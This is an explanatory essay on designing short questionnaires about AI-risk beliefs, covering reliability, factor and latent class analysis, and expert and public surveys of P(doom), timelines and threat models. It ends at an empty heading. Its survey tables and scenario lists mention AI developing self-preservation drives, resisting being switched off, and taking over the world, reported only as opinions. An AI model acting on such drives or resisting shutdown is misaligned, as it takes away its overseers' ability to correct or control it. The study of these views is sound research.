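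A conditional question separates two people who both put P(doom) at 9%: "Suppose transformative AI arrives by 2050. How likely is it to cause a catastrophe?" One answers 10% and the other 90%. Multiplying each person's answer by their probability that transformative AI arrives by 2050 gives back their P(doom), but nobody can work out those two probabilities from the 9% alone.

The conditional question is harder to answer. A person with a long timeline has to imagine a world that they consider 10% likely and decide how it came about. If they imagine that a sudden breakthrough brought transformative AI decades early and left no time to prepare, they might give a higher risk than they would for the transformative AI they expect around 2090. Bensinger's snapshot avoids this by asking what happens if the AI is built at all, without a date. But multiplying that answer by the probability of arrival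 by 2050 gives the P(doom) for 2050 only if the risk is the same whenever the AI arrives.

Some people will also overlook the word "suppose" and give their ordinary P(doom), which makes those with long timelines look far less worried about transformative AI than they are. Someone with a long timeline and a high risk estimate would say 9% instead of 90%. The mistake hardly matters for someone with a short timeline and a low risk estimate, who would say 9% instead of 10%.

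Others may skip the question altogether. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) weights a question's expected information by the chance that people will answer it, estimated from how often they answered earlier questions with the same number of options. Suppose 95% of people would answer the yes-or-no P(doom) question and 70% the conditional one. Among the four equally common types, the P(doom) question would then yield 0.95 × 0.81 = 0.77 bits per person asked, and the conditional question 0.70 × 1 = 0.70. The conditional question would need a response rate of at least 77% to be the better choice.

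### The error in a single answer

Most people's views fall somewhere between the extremes, so the usual way to describe them is by a position on a scale. Psychologists treat a person's answer as the sum of a true position and an error. Revelle and Condon, in *Reliability from α to ω*, credit this idea to Charles Spearman, who published it in 1904. Reliability is the share of the variance in people's answers that comes from their true positions:

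reliability = 1 − (error variance ÷ total variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root.

Dahlgren wants her plot to use a scale from −1 to 1. If answers on that scale have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a question has a reliability of 0.5, the total variance is 0.25 and half of it, 0.125, is error. The typical error is the square root of 0.125, or about 0.35. If errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within about twice that distance, so a person's position is uncertain by about plus or minus 0.7. Someone who scores 0 could be anywhere between −0.7 and 0.7, which is 70% of the axis.

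Since both people's answers contain errors, they would have to score about 1.0 apart, half the length of the axis, before a listener could be confident that they really differ. On a plot with one such question per axis, error would account for half of the variance in the gaps between people.

Extreme answers are especially misleading, since people who score far from the average tend to have errors that pushed them there. The best estimate of a true position therefore lies closer to the mean:

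estimated position = mean + reliability × (answer − mean)

If the mean is 0 and the reliability 0.5, the best estimate for someone who scores 0.8 is 0.4, give or take 0.5. If the same person answers again next month, the most likely score is also about 0.4, even if their views haven't changed. Revelle and Condon mention the "Sports Illustrated jinx" as a popular example. Athletes who appear on the magazine's cover after an outstanding season often do worse afterwards, because that season was partly luck.

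Reliability doesn't show whether everyone understood the question the same way. Revelle and Condon use the example of the questionnaire item "I enjoy a lively party". The answer depends on how extraverted a person is, their mood that day, and what they take "lively" and "party" to mean. Mood changes, but a person's reading of the words may stay the same for years. Someone who always counts disempowerment as doom will answer consistently, which raises the question's reliability even though other people understand "doom" differently.

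Memory can have a similar effect. Shavelson (2009) notes in *Lee J. Cronbach*, a memoir of the psychologist, that people who remember their earlier answers seem more consistent when they retake a test. This is a particular problem for P(doom), because people who discuss AI risk often have a number ready.

Reliability also depends on who answers. Suppose a researcher puts the question with a reliability of 0.5 to a like-minded group, whose true positions have only a quarter of the variance. If the errors are as large as before, the reliability falls to 0.2. So a question that works well with the general public could be nearly useless for telling AI safety researchers apart if their views are similar. Revelle and Condon describe a real case in which a narrower group affected a result. Scottish participants took the same ability test at the ages of 11 and 80, and the two sets of scores had a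 correlation of 0.66. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) The less able children were less likely to take the test again at 80, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.73.

### Asking more than one question on an axis

Averaging the answers to several questions reduces the error. If the errors are independent, the error variance of an average of *n* answers is 1/*n* of what it is for one answer, while the variance of the true positions stays the same. A question with a reliability of 0.5 has equal amounts of both. With two such questions, the reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + ½) = 0.67, and with four it is 1 ÷ (1 + ¼) = 0.8. The general rule is the Spearman–Brown formula, in which ρ₁ is the reliability of one question:

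ρₙ = nρ₁ ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ₁)

The gains soon become expensive. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take nine questions on a single axis.

The traditional derivation assumes that the questions are parallel, meaning they measure the same thing equally well. Ellis and Sijtsma, in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, show that this assumption is stricter than necessary for long tests. If a researcher draws questions at random from a large pool and their errors are uncorrelated, reliability normally approaches 1 at the predicted rate, even when the questions measure several different things. In their simulations, however, the formula could overestimate the reliability of short tests that measured several things. Two or three questions about AI risk make a very short test, and they can easily cover different subjects by accident.

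*Myths and paradoxes of classical test theory (I)* points out that an extra question can even make a test worse. Suppose a researcher has one question with a reliability of 0.5 and adds another that people answer purely by guesswork. If the answers to both vary equally, their sum has a reliability of only 0.25. Questions can also share an error. If two of them use the word "doom", a person who reads the word unusually will misread both questions, and averaging the answers won't remove the error.

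It therefore helps to know where the errors come from. Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalisability theory to divide the error among sources such as the questions, the occasion and the scorers. Shavelson describes how researchers used it in the 1980s to measure how well American military personnel did their jobs. Judges watched them do tasks such as repairing a jet engine. The judges hardly disagreed, but people's performance varied a lot from task to task, so the cheapest way to improve the measurement was to use one well-trained judge and more tasks. Similarly, if most of the error in a question about AI risk comes from its wording, asking it in different words will help more than repeating it a week later.

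To measure the reliability of a single question, a researcher has to ask the same people again later and hope that they have neither changed their minds nor remembered their answers. Cronbach's alpha, the most widely used reliability coefficient, needs only one session, but it compares answers to different questions about the same subject, so it can't be calculated when there is only one question per axis.

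### Why related beliefs can look unrelated

Errors also make correlations look weaker than they are. If two beliefs have a true correlation ρ, and the questions about them have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the correlation between the answers will be about

observed correlation = ρ × √(r₁ × r₂)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and each of the two questions has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that one variable explains in the other, so a researcher would conclude that timelines explain 9% of the variance in people's views of the risk, when they really explain 36%. More respondents won't help, because they only make the estimate of 0.3 more precise.

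A researcher who knows the reliabilities can reverse the calculation to estimate the true correlation. Revelle and Condon note that some critics consider it a mistake to use classical reliability figures this way. The correction also fails if the two questions share an error. For example, people who read "catastrophe" loosely may give higher answers to both questions for that reason alone, which would make the beliefs look more closely related than they are.

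### Finding the axes

When many people have answered a long questionnaire, researchers can use the correlations between questions to find out how many axes are needed to summarise the answers. Principal component analysis first finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most from person to person. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with any earlier ones, that captures the most remaining variance, and repeats this step until none is left. If the first few sums capture most of the variance, a few numbers can summarise the whole questionnaire fairly well.

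For example, suppose a questionnaire has two questions about danger (how likely disempowerment is, and how likely AI is to pursue goals of its own) and two about policy (whether to slow development, and whether to restrict open weights). The researcher rescales each set of answers to a variance of 1, which makes a total of 4. Questions in the same pair have a correlation of 0.5, and questions in different pairs have a correlation of 0.1. The analysis gives these components:

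| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All four answers added together | 1.7 | 42.5% |
| Danger answers minus policy answers | 1.3 | 32.5% |
| Difference between the two danger answers | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Difference between the two policy answers | 0.5 | 12.5% |

Two numbers per person would therefore keep 75% of the variance. The sum of all four answers runs from people who are relaxed and permissive to people who are worried and restrictive. The danger-minus-policy score identifies people who want stricter or looser policies than others with the same worries.

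Factor analysis assumes that a few unobserved variables, called factors, produce the correlations between answers. Each answer is a weighted sum of the factors plus a part unique to that question, which includes its error. In the example, two factors reproduce the correlations exactly. One affects the danger answers and the other affects the policy answers, each with a weight (or loading) of 0.71, and the two factors have a correlation of 0.2. The correlation between answers in the same pair is the product of their loadings, 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. For answers in different pairs, the product also includes the correlation between the factors, 0.71 × 0.2 × 0.71 = 0.1.

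Unlike principal components, factors describe only what the answers have in common, so factor analysis is better suited to finding the beliefs behind them. Someone who wants a short set could keep one question for each factor. But each question would be only a rough measure of its factor, because it shares only half its variance with that factor.

Neither method can find an axis that the questionnaire doesn't cover. If nobody asks about misuse, no misuse factor will appear, however much people disagree about it. The researcher also names the factors, and someone else might, given the same loadings, call the danger factor "pessimism" or "trust in technology".

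Unreliable questions also make views seem to need more axes than they do. If two beliefs have a true correlation of 0.6, their first principal component captures 80% of their variance. If measurement error lowers the observed correlation to 0.3, the share falls to 65%, and the beliefs look more like two separate subjects.

### Choosing the next question

Another approach is to build a set one question at a time. At each step, the researcher works out how much every remaining question would add to what the earlier answers already reveal, and picks the one that would add most. This is a greedy method, because it takes the best immediate gain and never reconsiders. *Project Hermes* (2026), which describes a system that checks health predictions from wearable devices by asking the wearer questions, uses this rule:

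gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

For the four equally common types, the timeline and risk questions would each give 1 bit of information if asked first, and the yes-or-no P(doom) question would give 0.81. If the researcher picks timeline first, risk would still add 1 bit but P(doom) only 0.5, so risk comes next. P(doom) would then add nothing, so it is left out.

Recalculating at each step prevents duplication. For example, a simple ranking could put a question about AGI by 2050 and one about transformative AI by 2050 at the top of the list because each is very informative on its own, even though a person's answer to one nearly settles their answer to the other.

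*On Design of Problem Token Questions in Quality of Experience Surveys* (Gupchup, Beyrami and colleagues, 2018) tested the greedy method on a real questionnaire, in which users could report problems such as echo or frozen video after an internet call. The Microsoft researchers wanted a shorter list that would still explain why users rated some calls as poor. In answers from about 450,000 calls, the first five questions the method chose, about 30% of the list, captured 94% of the information. The method did better than picking questions at random or by how well each one predicted poor ratings on its own.

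They also had to remove a bias from the data first, because a greedy method would have treated it as real information. In the original questionnaire, people ticked the problem at the top of the list unusually often because of its position. When the researchers randomised the order, reports of that problem fell by more than a fifth.

Checking every possible set of questions quickly becomes impractical as the list grows. The greedy method is much faster, and it is guaranteed to capture at least 63% as much information as the best set of the same size, if each question adds less as the set gets larger. In practice it often does better. *Project Hermes* reports that on synthetic data the greedy method achieved 94% of the information gain of a method that plans three questions ahead, and took one or two seconds instead of more than thirty.

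The guarantee fails when questions are informative only in combination. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people expect AI to strengthen the institutions they trust. The researcher could ask whether AI will give more power to governments or to companies, and which of the two the person trusts more. The two answers together show whether the person expects this. But if opinion is evenly split on both questions and the answers are unrelated, neither answer alone gives any information about it, so a greedy method would assign no value to asking either question first.

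The best choice of questions also depends on what they are supposed to reveal. Gupchup and colleagues had a single target, the rating of the call. *NBQ* (2026), a method for building user profiles, picks the question whose answer should reveal the most about the answers to all the others on its list. This is closer to the aim of a short set of questions on AI risk, although the result depends on the list. If half of the questions concern timelines, a timeline question will look very informative.

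*Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) proposes a way to shorten surveys by predicting the missing answers, but adds that it may be best to reserve some questions for especially important topics, if asking directly gives a smaller error than predicting the answer. This is another reason to ask about a slowdown directly.

In conversation, the best question also depends on the previous answer. The mathematician Cook illustrates this with height and sex. Asking whether an adult is at least 67 inches tall splits the population in half, but once the person's sex is known, it is better to ask women about 64 inches and men about 70. Similarly, a questioner who has just heard a short timeline might ask whether the risk is above 30%, and one who has heard a long timeline might ask whether it is above 3%. A printed set of questions can't adapt, but it can ask for a number instead of a yes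 or no, so it doesn't need a threshold.

### Breadth against precision

With a fixed number of questions, covering more axes means measuring each less precisely. Suppose there is time for four questions, each with a reliability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1.

| Axes covered | Questions per axis | Reliability | Error in a person's position | Total information, if the axes are unrelated |
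|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | ±0.7 | 2.0 bits |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | ±0.5 | 1.6 bits |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | ±0.35 | 1.2 bits |

The figures for information assume that true positions and errors both follow bell curves, so that an axis with reliability ρ yields ½ log₂(1 ÷ (1 − ρ)) bits. By this measure, it is best to spread questions across axes, because the first question on a new axis yields more information than another question on an old one. The advantage shrinks if the axes are correlated. If all four questions measured the same belief, they would yield only 1.2 bits in total, even if they were intended to measure different axes.

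Researchers often make the same choice in practice, shortening questionnaires so that they can measure more things in one session (Widaman, Little and colleagues, 2011).

But counting bits treats every axis as equally worth knowing about. Cronbach had also hoped that Shannon's theory would apply to reliability. According to Shavelson, this didn't work out, but it led him to statistical theories of decision-making and to the question of what people use test results for. In 1957 he wrote that greater coverage, or "bandwidth", makes a test less dependable, and that every decision has its own best balance between the two. This contradicted the conventional view that a test should always be as dependable as possible.

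Psychologists call this the bandwidth–fidelity dilemma. *Bandwidth-Fidelity Dilemma*, in the Encyclopedia of Personality and Individual Differences, describes the hypothesis that broad measures can predict broad outcomes moderately well, but that the best predictor of a specific outcome is a narrow measure that closely matches it. A general question about how dangerous AI is might therefore give a fair idea of which side a person takes in most debates about AI, but it would be a poor way to find out whether they want to ban the release of open weights.

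One question per axis is usually enough to compare large groups, since the average of 100 people's answers has a margin of only about ±0.1. To follow one person over time, it would be better to ask four questions on the axis that matters most than one on each of four axes. Even then, the score would have to move by about 0.5, a quarter of the scale, before a listener could be confident that the person had changed their mind.

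## Surveys: which beliefs about AI risk go together

Few surveys have asked the same people enough questions about AI risk to show how strongly their beliefs are correlated. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who took part rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, using a language model to extract their objections to arguments about existential risk.

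| Statement, shortened | Agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
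| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who thought future AIs would be tools also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" worldview. People with the opposing worldview, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expect AIs to develop self-preservation drives and want technical researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

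These beliefs also went with opinions about when developers *should* build AGI. People who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, and those who wanted it never built rated it 1.8. So in this group, one could infer a good deal about a person's beliefs from their answer to a policy question, and vice versa.

Belief in the moral status of AI hardly correlated with anything else, which makes it a candidate for a further axis. Anyone who wants to know a person's view of AI welfare will therefore have to ask about it directly. Field says support for it was similar across professions, but safety researchers averaged a full point more than academics. That gap is weak evidence, because all nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people.

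### Two camps or one axis

Field's claim that experts "cluster into two viewpoints" goes further than the evidence. The correlation network includes only statements Field chose for having the strongest correlations, and it leaves out any link below 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 means one answer explains about 6% of the variance in the other. With 100 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.06 to 0.43.

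Field also doesn't report a cluster analysis or a factor analysis. Correlations between beliefs don't show that people fall into separate groups. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light group. To show that there are two camps, Field would need to find many experts near each end of the range of views and few in the middle.

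The two worldviews are also nearly opposites by definition. Someone who thinks AIs will have no drives of their own can hardly expect drives for self-preservation to emerge. The simplest reading is therefore that these experts differ along one axis, from seeing AI as a tool to seeing it as an agent. That axis resembles Dahlgren's disempowerment axis more than her threat-model axis, because none of the nine statements is about misuse by people. Field took the statements from objections to existential risk, so opinions on terrorism, the concentration of power or open weights could not form an axis.

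Field also found that experts who knew terms such as "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on) were less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the correlation could also arise because worried people have more reason to read it. When Field gave respondents a short passage on AI risk, their opinions barely changed.

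### What researchers worry about when nobody prompts them

Only 3.4% of AI researchers mentioned existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team at University College London invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. The response rate was 7.6%. The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, giving each up to three labels. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

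The 3.4% figure covers a narrow category. Karanam, the team's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0% of answers, superintelligent or sentient systems for 2.0%, and disempowerment for 1.0%. Adding these to the 3.4% gives at most 10.4%, or less if some answers carried two of the labels.

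Closed questions give a very different impression. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability of extinction or a similar outcome. Its *FAQ* gives medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question.

Both kinds of result can be right. Suppose every researcher gave extinction a 5% chance but named misinformation as their greatest worry, because they thought it was already doing serious harm. Existential risk would then score zero on the open question and have a median of 5% on the closed one. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, and a closed one with what they think of a danger once someone has raised it.

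Researchers disagree about which of these is worth knowing. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability of extinction hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that it is important to know whether researchers consider existential risk a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. For a short set of questions on this subject, the closed form is clearly better. If 3.4% of people mention existential risk, learning whether someone did provides only about 0.2 bits of information on average, and it reveals almost nothing about how the other 96.6% differ.

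The open answers are more useful for designing a threat-model question. Dahlgren offers two options, bad actors and AI systems that seek to eliminate humanity. A generous count for bad actors includes malicious use, misuse, misinformation, manipulation, fraud and concentration of power, which total 36.0%. The four categories about advanced AI add another 10.4%. So even if no answer carried two of these labels, more than half of the researchers named only other concerns, such as unemployment, bias or hype.

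Someone who worries most about jobs can still have an opinion about which catastrophe is more likely, and may fear engineered pathogens more than rogue AI. But people who expect harm mainly from ordinary use fit neither option. Adding a third option for harm that nobody intends, and a fourth for "no serious risk", would avoid this.

"Misuse" would also be a poor label for an option. Karanam found that respondents rarely specified who would misuse AI or whether they would mean to do harm. One answer in the malicious use category mentions bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations together. An option such as "people using AI to cause mass deaths or seize power" would exclude careless use, but would still combine terrorism with a power grab.

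O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether AGI is inevitable, without defining AGI. 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). Yet they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

This is hard to fit on an axis from "doomer" to "accelerationist". Believing that AGI is coming seems to raise both concern about it and enthusiasm for it, presumably in different people. So a question about whether or when AGI will arrive would separate those who take the idea seriously from those who don't, but it wouldn't show which believers want to slow AI development.

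### Sorting people into classes

Latent class analysis looks for groups of people directly. It assumes that everyone belongs to one of a few hidden classes, and that people in the same class have the same probability of giving each answer. Within a class, the answers to different questions are supposed to be independent. Any correlation in the whole population then comes from mixing the classes together. For a model with *K* classes,

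P(a set of answers) = Σ (share of class *k*) × (product of the probabilities of those answers in class *k*)

where the sum runs over all *K* classes.

Suppose 40% of people belong to a worried class and 60% to a relaxed one. Each worried person has an 80% chance of being very concerned about privacy and, independently, an 80% chance of being very concerned about jobs. For relaxed people, both chances are 20%. Overall, 44% are very concerned about each subject. If the two concerns were unrelated, 19% would be very concerned about both, but the actual share is 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 28%. Someone very concerned about both has a 91% chance of belonging to the worried class (0.256 ÷ 0.28).

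In a real survey, researchers know only the answers. A computer starts with random guesses for the size of each class and its probabilities. It works out how likely each respondent is to belong to each class, uses this to improve the guesses, and repeats these two steps until the guesses stop changing.

In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) applied the method to 5,255 American adults whom the Pew Research Center had surveyed in August 2024. They used six questions about specific concerns (bias, impersonation, privacy, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job losses) and three about general attitudes (whether people are more excited or concerned about AI, whether they trust it with important decisions, and whether regulation has gone far enough). They arrived at four classes.

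| Class | Share | Typical answer on the six concerns | Distrust AI with important decisions | Think regulation hasn't gone far enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Widely spread, often little or no concern | Fewest; 38% trust it | Evenly divided |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned | 46% | 44% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned | 68% | 65% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned | 79% | 67% |

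Four is partly a matter of judgement. Adding a class always makes a model fit the data at least as well, so researchers use a score called the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters. A lower score is better. Here the BIC kept falling all the way to seven classes, the most that Rafe and colleagues tried:

| Classes | BIC | Improvement on one class fewer |
|---|---|---|
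| 1 | 114,064 | |
| 2 | 103,665 | 10,399 |
| 3 | 100,067 | 3,598 |
| 4 | 98,939 | 1,128 |
| 5 | 98,252 | 687 |
| 6 | 97,686 | 566 |
| 7 | 97,584 | 102 |

The researchers stopped at four classes because the gains from adding more were shrinking and because the five-class model included a class with only 1.5% of the sample. The same four classes reappeared when they left out any one question, and the classes looked similar among Republicans and Democrats.

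Rafe and colleagues' results suggest that most Americans line up along a single continuum from low to high concern, although the researchers themselves conclude otherwise. Three of the four classes, which together contain 89% of people, differ mainly in whether they are somewhat, very or extremely concerned about everything on the list. The remaining class is mostly even less concerned. Latent class analysis can only find classes, so it will divide a continuum into steps like these.

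The analysis assumed that answers within a class were independent, but in 26 of the 36 pairs of questions they weren't. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to questions sharing a response scale and don't think it invalidates the classes. It is also what one would expect if the classes are slices of a continuum, since people near the top of a slice would be more worried about everything than people near the bottom.

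Opinion on regulation is the best candidate for a second axis. Rafe and colleagues measured association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Values were 0.33 to 0.45 between pairs of the six concerns, but only 0.09 to 0.17 between each concern and opinion on regulation. Demand for rules was barely higher in the most alarmed class (67%) than in the class below it (65%). The regulation question had three answer options and the concern questions had five, which may explain some of the difference in association.

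People who were more alarmed about AI also thought speeding, drink-driving and other dangers on local roads were worse. Rafe and colleagues see this as evidence that a general worldview shapes how people perceive risks. It could also reflect a habit of choosing strong answers. Either way, a question about concern partly measures something unrelated to AI. Asking for the probability of a defined event might reduce this problem, although people who worry more in general may also give higher probabilities.

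A questioner still needs to ask people their views, because background predicts them poorly. Age, sex, education, politics, income and the other characteristics together explained very little about which class people belonged to (the model's pseudo-R², roughly the share of variance explained, was 0.025).

### People who expect both great risks and great benefits

Latent profile analysis does the same job as latent class analysis for numerical ratings. Luye Bao and colleagues (2025) used it to compare 2,352 AI scientists with the public according to how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues report these shares:

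| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

A question about risk alone gives the least accurate picture of the largest group of scientists, those who are ambivalent. An ambivalent scientist and a sceptical one might give the same answer about danger, but the ambivalent one also expects AI to do a great deal of good and may be much less willing to slow it down. None of Dahlgren's five questions is about benefits, though her question about regulation would probably capture some of this difference, since people weigh risks against benefits when deciding how much regulation they want.

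The sizes of these groups differ widely between studies. In a 2020 survey of 2,700 American adults by Bao and colleagues, which Rafe and colleagues summarise, 33.3% were negative, 28.5% ambivalent, 24.0% tepid, 7.5% ambiguous and 6.6% indifferent. In the other study, 45.9% were ambiguous. Opinion may have changed since 2020, but a sixfold difference in the size of the ambiguous group suggests that the labels don't refer to fixed types of people.

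Among ordinary Germans, risk and benefit look more like opposite ends of one scale. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,100 people about things AI might do within ten years, such as diagnosing illness, driving cars or deciding about people's deaths. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. People whose average risk ratings were higher tended to give lower benefit ratings, with a correlation of −0.64.

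The random selection of scenarios probably exaggerates this relationship a little. Riskier scenarios also tended to seem less useful (a correlation of −0.52 across the 71 scenarios), so someone who got an unpleasant set would report both more risk and less benefit. Even so, the relationship is strong enough that asking about benefits as well as risk would add less information about a typical German than about an AI scientist.

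How likely people thought a scenario was had little to do with how risky they thought it was. Across scenarios, the correlation was 0.15, which is too small to distinguish from zero with only 71 scenarios. People rated criminal misuse of AI near the top for both likelihood and risk, but they also strongly expected self-driving cars and thought it very unlikely that AI would become a member of the family. Across people, those who expected more of the 71 scenarios saw slightly more risk, with a correlation of 0.21. This second correlation is the relevant one for a short set of questions about a person's views, and it suggests that expectations and fears need separate questions.

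These expectations aren't quite timelines, because a person who thinks AI will probably drive cars within ten years hasn't said when AI will match people at most cognitive tasks. The results also may not apply outside Germany. Brauner told Dolan (2025, *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*) that the gloomy ratings could reflect German culture or the team's choice of topics.

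### How specialists differ from each other

People who work on AI safety have thought about these questions for longer, and they disagree in more specific ways. In August 2020, the researchers behind *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* contacted 135 people at AI safety and governance organisations and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other":

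- a single hostile AI quickly takes over the world;
- many AI systems, which training has accidentally taught to seek influence, cause a catastrophe once they are capable enough;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose some influence over the future;
- AI makes a war between people catastrophic;
- someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Respondents disagreed widely despite these similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

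Bensinger asked in the comments whether people who favoured one scenario tended to favour another. One of the survey's organisers replied that only some scenarios were correlated, and only weakly. This is evidence against a threat-model axis from misuse to misalignment. If specialists differed along such an axis, those who gave a high probability to one of the three misalignment scenarios would usually have given high probabilities to the other two.

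Six probabilities that add up to 100% have an average correlation of −0.2 if they all vary equally, so weak correlations are roughly what unrelated opinions would produce. A single score would therefore lose most of what distinguishes these specialists' threat models. The organisers caution that respondents skipped scenarios they had considered for less than an hour, which may have weakened the correlations. The survey is also six years old, and when it was run, 69% of respondents had already lowered their estimate for a sudden takeover by one hostile AI since entering the field.

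In May 2021 Bensinger sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research, and second because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The 44 replies had medians of 20% and 30%, and averages of about 30% and 40%. One informed reader, who posted a forecast in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (2021), had expected an average of 14%.

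Many respondents gave similar answers to both questions, but some gave very different ones. One answered 26% and 66%, partly because researchers might solve alignment but the company that builds the AI might not use the solution. Another answered 20% and 50% because they thought deployment mattered a lot and didn't seem to count as technical research. A single estimate of the risk from misalignment doesn't show whether a person thinks that technical research will fail or that companies will ignore it.

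Answers also varied between organisations. On the question about AI not doing what its deployers want, the five people who named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Bensinger worked, averaged 80%, and those who named OpenAI averaged 21%. Answers to the 2020 survey averaged only 23% for existential catastrophe from *any* AI-related cause. Bensinger's five colleagues explain part of the gap between the two surveys, but without them his survey's average would still have been about 35%. Small surveys of specialists can evidently differ a lot depending on who is invited, who replies and how the questions are worded, so none of these averages represents the field.

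### Timelines and estimates of risk

The most direct measurement of how timelines relate to P(doom) comes from a February 2026 survey of people about to attend a small summit for leaders in the field of existential risk. The summit's organisers ran the survey, and 59 respondents agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the middle half ranged from 14% to 50%. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical work.

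People who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. With 59 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to zero. Taken at face value, a correlation of −0.25 means that timelines explain 6% of the variance in the risk estimates. Using someone's timeline to predict their risk estimate would reduce the typical error from 24.2 percentage points, the standard deviation of the estimates, to 23.4. That is a gain of about 0.05 bits of information.

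The real relationship could be stronger, because errors in the answers weaken correlations. It could also be stronger in a more varied group, since half of these people expected AGI between 2031 and 2036. The 2100 deadline is unlikely to have created a correlation artificially in the way Dahlgren's 2050 deadline could, because everyone's 50% date was 2045 or earlier, which leaves more than 50 years for a catastrophe.

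The relationship is also small and in the same direction in the other populations. Germans who expected more from AI within ten years saw slightly more risk, and researchers who thought AGI inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment more often. These relationships are too weak to justify dropping either the timeline question or the disempowerment question from a short set.

Timelines may be more closely related to people's priorities. The summit's organisers asked whether the field should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average answer was 0.78 for people seizing power with the help of AI and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. But respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards fewer.

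That doesn't show that people with later timelines fear misalignment less than human power grabs, because an attendee can think misalignment is the greatest danger and still think that it already receives enough money. A question about threat models should therefore ask what people expect to go wrong rather than what they would fund. Critics also pointed out that the organisers had invited people with broadly similar views, and that the event's reading list included memos in favour of more work on AI-assisted power grabs.

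The answers about disempowerment showed a familiar ambiguity in the term. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if AI systems ran a world that still reflected considered human preferences.

### How many axes each population needs

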